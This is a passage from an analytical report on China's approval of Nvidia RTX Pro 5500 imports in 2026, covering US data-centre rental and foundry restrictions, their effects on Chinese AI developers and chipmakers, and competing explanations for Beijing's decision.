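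Each H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so 760 of them would reach the limit. DeepSeek trained V3, the model it released in 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s. That cluster would have been almost three times the limit. Tencent's 100,000 rented processors would be at least 130 times the limit if each was as fast as an H200. Small customers can still rent chips without a licence, but a company training a leading model can't get nearly enough that way.

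The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop, so ByteDance and Alibaba can keep using foreign data centres for some of their core business. Chatbots and the training of large language models are not exempt.

The rule's legal basis is less secure for existing services than for new chips. Export controls apply when someone ships or transfers a product, and a data centre that keeps renting out chips it already owns does neither. Centres that continue without a licence could face "future export restrictions", but the rule does not ban them directly from doing so. Morrison Foerster called some of the bureau's assertions about earlier data-centre arrangements contestable. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and the bureau could still change the details.

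On 17 November, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

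### Could the card replace rented chips?

The rule probably made the RTX Pro 5500 more attractive, because a company can own the card and run it inside China. The rule may explain some of the growth in orders between October and December, but the dates of the additional orders are not public, and some could have come before the rule.

The cards could replace only a small part of the lost capacity. Matching one H100 would take an estimated 3.3 cards that fall just below the export limit. Replacing the projected overseas supply of 1 million H100 equivalents would therefore take 3.3 million cards, more than Nvidia's reported limit for worldwide production in 2027. The 300,000 to 600,000 cards implied by Reuters's range would match only about 90,000 to 180,000 H100s.

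The rule applies to chips in the export categories for advanced processors. If the RTX Pro 5500 is exempt from those categories because it is a workstation card, a data centre in Malaysia could fill its racks with the cards and rent them to ByteDance without a licence. Foreign data centres would then compete with buyers in China for the limited supply.

### Effects on Moonshot, Z.AI and the larger companies

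Moonshot and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, both faced delays by late November, according to a Reuters report based on people familiar with the two companies and summarised in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It then hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but one source said the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

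Moonshot rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas providers. It usually releases a major model every six months but expected that interval to double, which could delay Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027. In The Business Times' version of the Reuters report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the delay would happen only if Moonshot lost all overseas access.

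The rule is unlikely to be the only cause of these delays. A model due in November should have been nearly finished when the rule took effect, and existing data-centre customers still had 90 days. American developers were also making it harder to use distillation, a cheap way to improve a model by training it on the answers of a stronger one. The Reuters report cites both the chip rule and these safeguards as reasons for the delays, without separating their effects.

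Moonshot's reliance on foreign data centres, which mostly offer Nvidia products, also seems to conflict with its earlier statement that it trained Kimi K3 entirely on Chinese chips. The company may use different chips for different models or for its experiments. If not, one of the two accounts is incomplete.

Neither company could easily use the RTX Pro 5500 for training instead. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model the size of GLM-5.5 would take 48,000GB of memory, so a single copy would need more than 570 cards. The finished model would fit on about 36 cards at one byte per parameter, so the cards would be more useful for running GLM-5.5 than for training it.

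The larger companies expected setbacks too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that reduced access to computing power could make a future Hunyuan model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres.

Some suppliers and lenders reacted before the 90 days were up. Kok and colleagues reported that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Bankers had also stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. These are stronger signs of disruption than the companies' forecasts because they are decisions that businesses had already made.

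### Where things stood in early December

By 5 December there was still no report that Nvidia had begun commercial deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500 to China. ByteDance and other Chinese companies had already tested linked cards for training, so they must have had access to some. These may have been early samples from Nvidia, or cards the companies bought elsewhere or tested abroad. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were also hedging against a shortage by planning to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips.

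Nvidia was under growing pressure in Washington over its business in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) described a congressional hearing and lawmakers' serious concern about chip smuggling. The authors' research firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If each chip and its share of the server and cooling uses about 1.4 kilowatts, that is roughly 1 million chips. The estimate comes from the firm's own data, and smuggled goods are hard to count.

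Nvidia's board responded to the pressure by setting up a committee on national security risks and export compliance. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, still expected the company to "double down on compliance", Kok and colleagues reported. If Nvidia does become more cautious, it might ask the Commerce Department for written confirmation before shipping large numbers of workstation cards to companies that run data centres.

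Nanos and colleagues also expected more legislation and named two bills. The Remote Access Security Act would give the government clearer power over chip rental, strengthening the weakest part of the November rule. The House of Representatives had passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data-centre services company Introl. The MATCH Act concerns exports of chipmaking equipment and would mainly affect foundries such as SMIC.

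Changing the exemption for workstation cards would threaten the orders more directly than either bill, since neither is mainly intended to stop Nvidia from shipping such a card to China. Congress could end the exemption for large orders, but the Commerce Department could do so without a new law. The department restricted the H20 with a letter to Nvidia, and another letter could stop the RTX Pro 5500 before most of the cards leave the factory.

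## What do the purchases mean for Chinese chipmakers?

By early December 2026 the RTX Pro 5500 had probably done Chinese chipmakers little harm, because Nvidia had not begun commercial deliveries and the leading Chinese makers could not meet demand anyway. If a million cards arrive, they could do real damage, mainly to the smaller companies. American restrictions in November had a larger effect than Beijing's signal. They pushed customers towards Chinese chips, but also cut some Chinese designers off from the foreign factories that made their products.

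### Share prices on 28 September

Shares in Chinese chip companies fell on Monday 28 September, the first trading day after The Information's story. That afternoon, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 香港商報, *AI晶片及GPU股下跌 傳内地批准科企採購英偉達先進晶片*, presented the falls alongside the news about the card. The table compares six companies with an index for the market where they trade.

| Company | Change in share price | Change in the index | Difference (percentage points) |
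|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC (Hong Kong) | -3.7% | -0.4% | -3.3 |
| Hua Hong (Hong Kong) | Nearly -5% | -0.4% | About -4.5 |
| Iluvatar CoreX (Hong Kong, mid-afternoon) | -10.3% | -0.4% | -9.9 |
| Biren (Hong Kong, mid-afternoon) | -8.2% | -0.4% | -7.8 |
| Cambricon (Shanghai) | -5.7% | -4.3% | -1.4 |
| Moore Threads (Shanghai) | -6.3% | -4.3% | -2.0 |

The choice of index matters because the markets moved in different directions. Hong Kong's main index, the Hang Seng, rose 0.54%, while its technology index, used in the table, fell 0.37%, according to 金融界's *港股收评：恒指涨0.54%、科指跌0.37%* (2026). Most mainland shares fell. *超4500只个股下跌！创业板指、科创综指均跌超4%* (马, 2026) reports that more than 4,500 declined, and the index for Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market lost 4.31%.

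Most of the fall in Cambricon and Moore Threads was therefore part of a general decline. The remaining 1.4 percentage points of Cambricon's fall are small for such a volatile share. It rose 5.5% on 23 October and 3.8% on the next trading day, then fell 5.7% the day after.

The Hong Kong falls are harder to dismiss, especially Iluvatar's. It sells inference chips to ByteDance, so it had more to lose than most if ByteDance bought a million Nvidia cards. But Iluvatar's shares had also fallen on the previous trading day, before the story appeared. Shares in companies that do not compete with the card fell even further, including those of the fibre-optic cable maker Yangtze Optical, which lost more than 16%. Chip shares were also weak in the United States that evening. 陈 (2026) reported in *美股半导体、存储股重挫，ARM跌超8%，SK海力士跌4.48%* that the chip designer Arm was down more than 8% in early trading. Nvidia's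 shares rose about 3%, but the company had just announced a record $150 billion increase in its share buyback programme.

The prospect of more Nvidia chips does not seem to have driven share prices. It should have lifted AI developers short of computing power, but MiniMax fell more than 9%, according to 每经网. The outlet also quoted a broker's warning about high American interest rates and noted that mainland investors were reluctant to buy before a long holiday.

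The story about the card may well have contributed to the falls on 28 September, but share prices don't show by how much. Hong Kong chip shares rose on 29 September although the Hang Seng fell (陈, 2026, *恒生指数收跌0.48%，半导体、房地产走强*). A day later, semiconductors were again among the worst performers on the mainland, where the main indexes all fell over the month (中金在线, 2026, *沪指收涨0.31% 医药股走强 半导体板块跌幅居前*). Even a clear market reaction would show only what investors expected chipmakers to lose.

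### How Nvidia sales could hurt Chinese makers

The most direct harm would be lost orders. At $11,400 each, a million cards would cost about 76 billion yuan, eight times Cambricon's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to Chinese suppliers.

Lost revenue could also reduce research spending. Cambricon spent about 13% of its revenue on research in those nine months. If Chinese companies lost 76 billion yuan in sales and would have spent the same share on research, they would have about 10 billion yuan less for developing new chips. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that all the money spent on the cards would otherwise have gone to Chinese chipmakers. A profitable company could also maintain its research budget by accepting lower profits. Cambricon had plenty of room to do this, since its profit was three times its research spending.

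The effect on software could last longer. A company that installs a million Nvidia cards will want to use them for years, and its engineers will keep writing and improving CUDA code for them. They would then do less of the work that makes Chinese chips easier to use, such as finding faults and speeding up common operations. When the company next needs chips, switching will still be expensive. However, Chinese companies had already bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, all of which run CUDA. The RTX Pro 5500 would mainly prolong their existing dependence on Nvidia's software.

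A chipmaker that already sells everything it can produce loses no sales when a customer also buys from Nvidia. Huawei said it could hardly meet Chinese demand, and DeepSeek and others were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia's cards mostly go to buyers who would otherwise have had no chips.

Chinese chipmakers could earn less even if they sell just as many chips, because Nvidia's sales could ease the scarcity that lets them charge more. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm IDC (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). If competition from Nvidia had lowered their average price by 8,000 yuan, a tenth of the price of an Ascend 950PR, Huawei would have earned about 4.6 billion yuan less.

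### How many Chinese chips could the cards replace?

A simple measure of the threat is the number of cards relative to the estimated 3.5 million AI chips that Chinese companies would supply in 2026.

| RTX Pro 5500 cards | Where the number comes from | Share of Chinese supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | Roughly what Bloomberg expected Nvidia to deliver in the first few months | 1.7% |
| 300,000 to 600,000 | Reuters's range of 5% to 10% of the October orders | 9% to 17% |
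| 1 million | The purchase ByteDance was considering in September | 29% |
| 3 million | Reported limit on Nvidia's worldwide production in 2027 | 86% |

The effect on Chinese chipmakers therefore depends far more on deliveries than on orders. Tens of thousands of cards would hardly affect the industry as a whole, but delivery of ByteDance's full order could.

These percentages treat one card as equal to one Chinese accelerator, which is only roughly true. The RTX Pro 5500 reads its memory about as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950PR but has only 66% to 75% as much. If memory size limits a buyer, a million cards would replace around 700,000 of Huawei's chips. For work that depends on fast links between chips, they would replace fewer. One card could replace more than one older or cheaper Chinese chip, since those may be less capable than the 950PR.

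The percentages also assume that every card takes a sale from a Chinese company. A better estimate of the lost sales is:

*lost sales* = *cards delivered* × *Chinese chips replaced per card* − *unmet demand*

The RTX Pro 5500 purchases would take sales from Chinese chipmakers only if they more than filled the existing shortage. In the October estimate, demand exceeded 5 million chips, while Chinese companies supplied 3.5 million and Nvidia just over 1 million, leaving a shortage of roughly 500,000. If each RTX Pro 5500 replaced 0.7 to 1 Chinese chip, a million of them would fill that shortage and take 200,000 to 500,000 sales from Chinese makers, or 6% to 14% of their supply. The 300,000 to 600,000 cards in Reuters's range would take at most 100,000 sales.

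Even these figures may be too high, because some buyers would choose the RTX Pro 5500 instead of another Nvidia card. For example, Nvidia has discontinued the RTX Pro 6000D, so some of the new cards will replace it. On the other hand, the cards will arrive in 2027, when demand and Chinese production should be higher. Chinese makers would be most exposed if their factories caught up with demand while Nvidia was still delivering.

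A loss that is small for the industry could be serious for one company. IDC's figures imply that suppliers shipped about 2 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. Cambricon's 5% share would be about 100,000 and Hygon's 3% about 60,000. If Nvidia delivered 60,000 cards and all of them replaced Hygon's products, Hygon would lose six months' worth of sales. Customers are more likely to give up chips from a smaller supplier than from Huawei, especially if they chose that supplier only because nothing better was available.

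IDC also found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and still led the market with 34%. Since the first H200s had not yet reached the mainland, these must have been other products. Chinese makers were gaining customers while Nvidia was still selling hundreds of thousands of chips, so the new card alone is less likely to stop their growth.

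### What the third-quarter results show

Chinese chip companies reported very fast growth for July to September 2026. The quarter ended three days after the story about the RTX Pro 5500, so these results predate any effect the card could have had on the companies.

| Company | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon | About 5.9 billion yuan | 45.5% in a year |
| Cambricon | 3.53 billion yuan | 104.5% in a year |
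| Moore Threads | 1.55 billion yuan | 1,774% in a year |
| MetaX | 1.5 billion yuan | 367% in a year |
| SMIC | $3.19 billion | 6.1% in a quarter |

Cambricon's net profit rose 148% to 1.40 billion yuan, according to its filing, 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) noted that its revenue and profit were both the highest for any quarter since it listed in 2020. Hygon earned roughly 1 billion yuan. Moore Threads' growth looks spectacular partly because its sales a year earlier were only about 83 million yuan. MetaX had forecast a result between a small loss and a small profit, so keeping up its research would be harder for it than for Cambricon if sales fell.

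These figures cover whole companies, including products that do not compete with the Nvidia card. Hygon also sells general-purpose processors, and SMIC makes chips for many kinds of device. The table omits Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips, because it is not listed on a stock exchange.

Balance sheets suggest that Chinese makers may not sell all the chips they can produce. Cambricon held 11.67 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September, up from 4.94 billion at the start of the year, according to *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (李, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue, minus profit and research spending, left about 1.6 billion yuan to cover the cost of the chips it sold and all its other expenses, so the inventory was enough for at least seven quarters of sales at that pace.

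Inventory includes raw materials and unfinished products, such as processors waiting for high-bandwidth memory, so Cambricon's inventory was not necessarily made up of chips it couldn't sell. Its advance payments to suppliers had quadrupled since January, which suggests that it was stocking up. *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026) reported that Cambricon had set a target of at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue for 2026 to 2028. To reach it, Cambricon would need about 10 billion yuan a quarter from October 2026, almost three times its latest quarterly revenue. Nvidia's sales in 2027 and 2028 could therefore hurt Cambricon more than its current results suggest.

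Hygon's accounts are more ambiguous. Customer prepayments fell from 2 billion yuan to 12 million yuan in nine months, while inventory rose 39% to 8.9 billion yuan, according to Ge (2026) in *Chart of the Day*. Hygon had delivered the prepaid orders, and few of those customers were paying in advance for more. Customers facing a severe shortage would normally be more willing to pay in advance. The shortage is well documented for Huawei's newest chips, but it may be milder for other suppliers.

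Despite strong results, shares in Hygon and Cambricon had fallen more than 40% by late October from their highs around July because investors feared that the AI boom was a bubble. A fall in a chipmaker's share price during that period is therefore poor evidence that the company was losing business to Nvidia.

### Chinese designers lose access to TSMC

On 19 November, the day its restrictions on overseas data centres took effect, the US Commerce Department also made it harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips made abroad. TSMC could previously check a Chinese design's computing power and other characteristics itself. If the chip fell outside American controls, TSMC could make it without an individual export licence. TSMC must now presume that advanced chips for the affected customers need a licence unless an exception applies.

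TSMC responded by halting affected orders for 16-nanometre and more advanced processes unless the customer had a licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Smaller numbers refer to newer generations of manufacturing technology, and most leading AI chips use 7 nanometres or less. Chinese designers could generally still order chips on the much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but only without high-bandwidth memory or the advanced packaging that joins it to a processor, which rules out a competitive chip for large AI models.

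The account comes from two unnamed people, although TSMC confirmed that it would comply with the new rules. The Financial Times had reported that Samsung also suspended some shipments. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. TSMC now also has to examine customers' parent companies and major shareholders more closely, including when an order comes through a foreign subsidiary or intermediary. This makes it difficult for a Chinese designer to keep ordering chips under another name.

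Foreign factories made about 1 million of the 3.5 million Chinese-designed chips in the October estimate, so up to 29% of that supply could be at risk. ByteDance may buy the same number of Nvidia cards, but losing the factories would be worse for the designers, because they could look for other buyers but would have no chips to sell without a foundry. The loss will probably be smaller than 1 million chips a year, because some designers may obtain licences and some chips may not be affected.

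Huawei is less exposed, because it already could not order advanced chips freely from TSMC. Designers who lose their place at TSMC or Samsung will probably turn to SMIC, which was running at 98% of capacity in November. SMIC could benefit from the extra demand, but Huawei, Cambricon and the newcomers would compete for the same production lines.

### Moving the 2027 Nvidia budgets

The American restrictions have also changed what the biggest customers plan to buy. Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported on 2 December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers (carried by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026).

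Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its budget to Chinese chips, and would move most of it if it lost all access to Nvidia chips. One source said Tencent had originally planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Half of that, 15 billion yuan, is more than 1.5 times Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. It would buy about 190,000 Ascend 950PRs at 80,000 yuan each, or 5% of the year's estimated Chinese supply. Alibaba planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas, so its shift could be larger.

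Tencent's budget also supports the suspicion that companies ordered more RTX Pro 5500 cards than they planned to buy. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance together had ordered more than 3 million by October. A third of those would cost Tencent about 76 billion yuan, two and a half times its reported minimum budget for all Nvidia chips in 2027. However, Tencent may have ordered less than a third or expected to pay over several years.

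Much of the money would go to companies that the buyers own or support. Alibaba planned to spend more with T-Head, its chip unit. ByteDance planned to spend more on its in-house chip project and would also keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. Tencent might favour Enflame, which it backs, though it was expected to keep Huawei as its largest Chinese supplier. Independent designers without a large customer behind them, such as Moore Threads and MetaX, did not appear among the expected winners.

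Reuters's sources thought limited production capacity could make the shift to domestic chips difficult, and in-house designs need a foundry as Huawei's do. If supply stays fixed, the additional spending will partly raise prices and some orders will be delayed. Total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies was also likely to slow, and Tencent's overall spending was likely to fall in 2027. Chinese chipmakers could then win a larger share of a budget that is growing more slowly or shrinking.

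The plans are not final. The companies were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce its rules, and could shift some of the spending back to Nvidia if enforcement was loose.

### Beijing's signal or Washington's restrictions?

Share prices in November are clearer evidence about the American restrictions than share prices on 28 September are about Beijing's signal. By midday on 13 November, Cambricon was up about 22% for the week and Hygon 7%, while the AI developers Z.AI and MiniMax were falling, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026). Such moves would be expected if investors thought Nvidia chips were about to become scarcer in China, which would help companies that sell Chinese chips and hurt those that need a lot of computing power.

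The new rules had not yet taken effect, so that week's gains probably came from investors anticipating tighter rules. Jensen Huang, a prominent critic of strict export limits, had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the Speaker of the House of Representatives said that support for restricting chip exports to China was growing.

Chip-related shares rose again on 30 November, when several suppliers of chipmaking equipment and packaging materials gained 20%, the most the exchange allows in a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). Zhao Xi, an investment director in Shanghai, attributed the rise partly to the American restrictions and partly to the market's hope that Huawei would be able to make over 100,000 of its newer Ascend chips a month, compared with tens of thousands at the time. Huawei had not confirmed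 that figure, and a fund manager may profit from such optimism.

Beijing's signal had no comparable effect on the chipmakers' business. No reports had emerged by early December of a customer cancelling an order for Chinese chips because of the RTX Pro 5500, and the sources that described the budget changes attributed them to the American rules. The signal could still hurt Chinese makers in 2027, once Nvidia delivers in volume.

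The American foundry restrictions may have made the card less of a threat to the Chinese makers that still have a factory. If Chinese designers lost all 1 million of their foreign-made chips and demand stayed the same, unmet demand would grow from about 500,000 chips to 1.5 million. ByteDance's million Nvidia cards could then all meet demand that Chinese companies couldn't.

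## What reasons do officials and analysts give, and do they hold up?

By early December 2026, no Chinese official had publicly explained why the industry ministry wanted to let companies buy the RTX Pro 5500, so the motives analysts have suggested are all inferences. The shortage of computing power is the best-supported explanation, but it can't by itself explain why Beijing encouraged purchases of this card while keeping hundreds of thousands of more powerful Nvidia chips in Hong Kong.

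### What officials have said on the record

The ministry had not commented publicly on the day the story appeared, according to *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips*. The foreign ministry has since stated a general position on American chips. On 12 November a journalist asked about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought several H200s despite US export controls. Spokesperson Mao Ning was not aware of the case but called China's position on American chip exports "consistent". Mao also accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and suppressing Chinese institutions without justification, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

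This complaint about American export controls does not explain China's own import decisions. Because the position has stayed the same, it also cannot explain why one regulator cancelled orders for an Nvidia workstation card in September 2025 and a ministry encouraged orders for a similar one in September 2026.

Beijing has given more reasons for keeping Nvidia chips out than for letting them in. Its reasons in August 2025 included the claim that the H20 was a "security risk", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Thrown Out of China* (2025). A month later, regulators reportedly concluded that Chinese processors were as good as the Nvidia chips on offer. Both reasons would also count against the RTX Pro 5500, so officials must have changed their minds or decided that something else mattered more.

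### What each explanation predicts

Six explanations fit at least part of the record. The table lists what one would expect to see if each were the main reason for the decision.

| Explanation | Timing | Choice of card | Volume | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve the shortage | When chips are scarce | Suited to the work most short of chips | Large | Few |
| Give AI companies time until Chinese chips suffice | As early as possible | Good for training | Enough to keep up with American rivals | Temporary permission |
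| Control imports | No particular date | One whose buyers officials can track | Capped | Detailed, perhaps including purchases of Chinese chips |
| Show goodwill or gain leverage with Washington | Close to a meeting | One that the US government wants to sell | Large enough to notice | Visible to American officials |
| Hedge against losing rented chips abroad | Before an expected US restriction | Able to replace the rented chips | Close to the rented capacity | Few |
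| Agencies have different aims | Hard to predict | Depends on the agency in charge | Varies | Inconsistent between agencies |

The explanations can overlap. Officials could have wanted to ease the shortage and to keep control of imports at the same time.

### Relieving the shortage

Charu Chanana, an investment strategist at the Danish bank Saxo, explained the decision as a way to relieve the shortage of computing power. The first news reports were consistent with this. *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that ByteDance wanted about a million cards because it needed more than Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could provide. Chanana interprets news for investors, so hers is an outsider's view of the decision.

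The timing fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. Chinese chipmakers had sharply raised their prices by 10 September, and Huawei's decision to limit foreign sales became public on 21 September. But chips had been scarce for months, and the ministry may have acted in September because the card was new. Nvidia added it to its website in mid-September.

The choice of card fits the companies' needs. They were short of chips for answering users' requests inside China, and the RTX Pro 5500 can do that work. They also wanted the most powerful Nvidia product they could legally obtain, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*. The ministry may only have agreed to the card the companies wanted, rather than choosing it itself.

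The planned supply was large enough to help. In September Nvidia planned to supply China with 500,000 RTX Pro 5500s a quarter, or 2 million a year. At 3.3 cards to one H100, a year's supply would equal about 600,000 H100s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips provide 22% of the AI computing power available to China and chips rented abroad another 23%, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*. The institute expected each of the two to reach the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026, which implies roughly 4.4 million from all sources. A year's supply of RTX Pro 5500s would add about 14% to that total.

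The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could have provided as much computing power as a full year of the planned card deliveries. If Beijing had only wanted to relieve the shortage, it would have let those H200s in.

The shortage explains why officials would accept more Nvidia chips, but not why they preferred the RTX Pro 5500 to the H200. The likely reasons are the H200's American licence terms and the fear of tampering, neither of which should be a problem if the RTX Pro 5500 needs no licence.

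Corporate lobbying may also have influenced officials. In August, The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* described the Chinese regulator as yielding to pressure from TikTok, which ByteDance owns, over imports of Nvidia processors. The concession was small because the chips were to stay in Hong Kong. ByteDance had an interest in making its shortage sound severe, but Huawei, which had no interest in helping Nvidia, described the same shortage.

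### Time for Chinese chips to catch up

Jeff Smith, who directs the Asian Studies Center at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that Beijing wants to push Nvidia out of China eventually but needs its chips for now. According to EconoTimes, he says the government is under pressure from two sides. Huawei wants American chips blocked so that Chinese companies buy its own, while Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek urgently need Nvidia's. The Communist Party has made self-sufficiency in chips a priority, but it believes that cutting off American chips now could severely damage China's AI companies. Smith thinks this conflict is why Beijing has repeatedly blocked and then allowed Nvidia imports since mid-2025.

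Heritage posted the commentary on 3 December, but it had appeared in the magazine The National Interest by 24 November, when RealClearPolitics' *China Wants Nvidia Out, Just Not Yet* (2026) linked to it. Smith therefore wrote it about two months after the ministry's signal and already knew about the American restrictions on overseas rental. The argument, as EconoTimes summarises it, covers H200s, rented chips and smuggling, but not the RTX Pro 5500.

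Smith also has a position to defend. *Don't Feed the Beast* (Smith, 2025) called selling H200s to China "a colossal mistake" and described Heritage as a strong supporter of export controls. Two months earlier, *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (Smith and Burack, 2025) had presented such controls as a way to prolong the American lead during a critical period. The case for cutting off Nvidia's chips is stronger if China needs them, and the new commentary recommends closing the remaining routes. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and Jensen Huang has warned that export controls encourage Chinese competitors, according to China Money Network's summary of an AFP explainer.

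Beijing's July plan to admit some H200s for training while promoting Chinese chips for inference supports Smith.

Smith argues that Beijing obtained Nvidia chips for training and largely reserved the domestic market for Huawei chips and inference. The RTX Pro 5500 is harder to fit into this account because buyers wanted it mainly for inference. Between July and September, Beijing may have relaxed the division between training and inference because companies could not get enough Chinese inference chips. Or it may never have enforced the division strictly, since companies had already bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026.

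Nvidia did not plan to begin commercial deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500 until the first quarter of 2027. Huawei expected to have its next AI chip ready in the same quarter, nine months ahead of schedule, according to China Money Network. If Beijing wanted only to help companies until that chip arrived, the H200s in Hong Kong would have been far more useful. But Huawei could finish the design early and still take a year or more to make enough chips, and Beijing might reasonably want Nvidia cards for that period too.

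Smith's argument that Beijing needs time is hard to disprove because Smith gives no date by which Nvidia should be out of China. If Beijing kept approving Nvidia purchases once Huawei could fill its customers' orders, the need for time would be a poor explanation.

### Control through case-by-case approval

An approval system lets officials decide which companies get Nvidia chips, how many they get and what they use them for. James reported that Beijing already did this with the H200. In September, the industry ministry also asked companies for quantities and intended uses, which officials would need to know to ration the cards.

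The internet regulator's ban on the RTX Pro 6000D had not given Beijing this control, as companies were still buying the card in 2026. Workstation cards are easier to buy through ordinary distributors than large data-centre systems, so a ban on them is hard to enforce. If companies were going to buy such cards anyway, officials could at least use an approval process to track how many they had and where they were. This is a sensible reason to permit purchases, although no source close to the ministry has reported it.

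A cap would be good evidence for the explanation, but no report has mentioned one. By October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million cards, three times what ByteDance had been considering in September. The ministry may still reject some of these orders. It may also have seen no need for a cap because Nvidia could supply only a fraction of the cards.

Beijing could also require companies to buy Chinese chips in return for permission to import Nvidia's. There is no evidence that the ministry set such a condition for the RTX Pro 5500, and it would work badly in a shortage. If ByteDance had to buy one Chinese chip for every two Nvidia cards, it would need 500,000 Chinese chips to get a million cards. That is almost as many as Huawei shipped to all its customers in the first half of 2026. Huawei was short of chips, so ByteDance would have to wait for it to supply them before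 importing the Nvidia cards it wanted.

Such a condition would do little for Huawei, which can already sell everything it makes. It could do more for smaller chipmakers that have trouble finding customers. It would also become more useful to Beijing as Chinese production grows, so officials might add it later.

Beijing's desire for control explains how it manages purchases of Nvidia chips better than why it allows them, since a government that wanted only control could block them all. Officials must have had another reason to want the cards, and the shortage is the obvious candidate.

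### Goodwill around the Xi–Trump meeting

Beijing might have approved the purchases as a friendly gesture to Washington, or to have something to trade for looser export controls. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in September 2026, the same month as the ministry's signal. The day after the story appeared, China's foreign ministry spoke of continuing a dialogue with Washington on AI.

The US trade representative said that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls. This is evidence against a bargain in which China would buy the cards and Washington would relax its rules. But it is limited evidence, for several reasons:

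- Export controls are American rules. The statement doesn't cover Chinese import permission, which is what the ministry was offering.
- Lower-level officials could have discussed chips even if the leaders did not.
- A government can make a friendly gesture without negotiating over it.
- The trade representative had a reason to play down the subject, because many members of Congress oppose chip sales to China and would have objected to a deal.

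The way the news came out is stronger evidence against the approval being a gesture to Washington. A gesture is useful only if the other side notices it, but the ministry told companies privately, and the public learned of the plan from two unnamed people. Chinese officials could have informed Washington in private, but no report says they did.

Approving H200 purchases would also have been a better gift to Washington, which takes 25% of the sales, or $7,500 per chip at a price of $30,000. If the RTX Pro 5500 needs no licence, the US government gets no such payment from its sales. Yet Beijing kept the H200s waiting in Hong Kong for weeks after the meeting.

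Washington would also probably not see the purchases as a favour. Nvidia would welcome the money, but Smith and many lawmakers regard selling AI chips to China as a concession by the United States.

Timing alone is weak evidence that diplomacy explains Beijing's chip decisions. In 2025, the internet regulator told companies to cancel their RTX Pro 6000D orders just before Trump and Xi were due to speak, as McKay points out in *China just Banned its Tech Giants from Buying NVIDIA Chips*. A ban before a call can be read as leverage and an approval around a meeting as goodwill, so diplomacy can explain either decision. The explanation would be more convincing if it could be used to predict which one Beijing would make.

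If Beijing was hoping for looser controls, it got little in return. Washington announced its restrictions on overseas data centres on 16 November, as Trump was heading to Asia. This doesn't reveal what Beijing intended in September, since diplomatic gestures often fail. Diplomacy may have made officials more willing to approve the card that month, but the evidence that it was the main reason is weak.

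### A hedge against losing rented chips

Chinese companies depended heavily on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and Washington could cut off their access, so cards inside China would be safer. The November rule cannot itself have caused the decision, because Washington announced the rule seven weeks after the story about the ministry. This explanation holds only if Chinese officials already expected some restriction by September.

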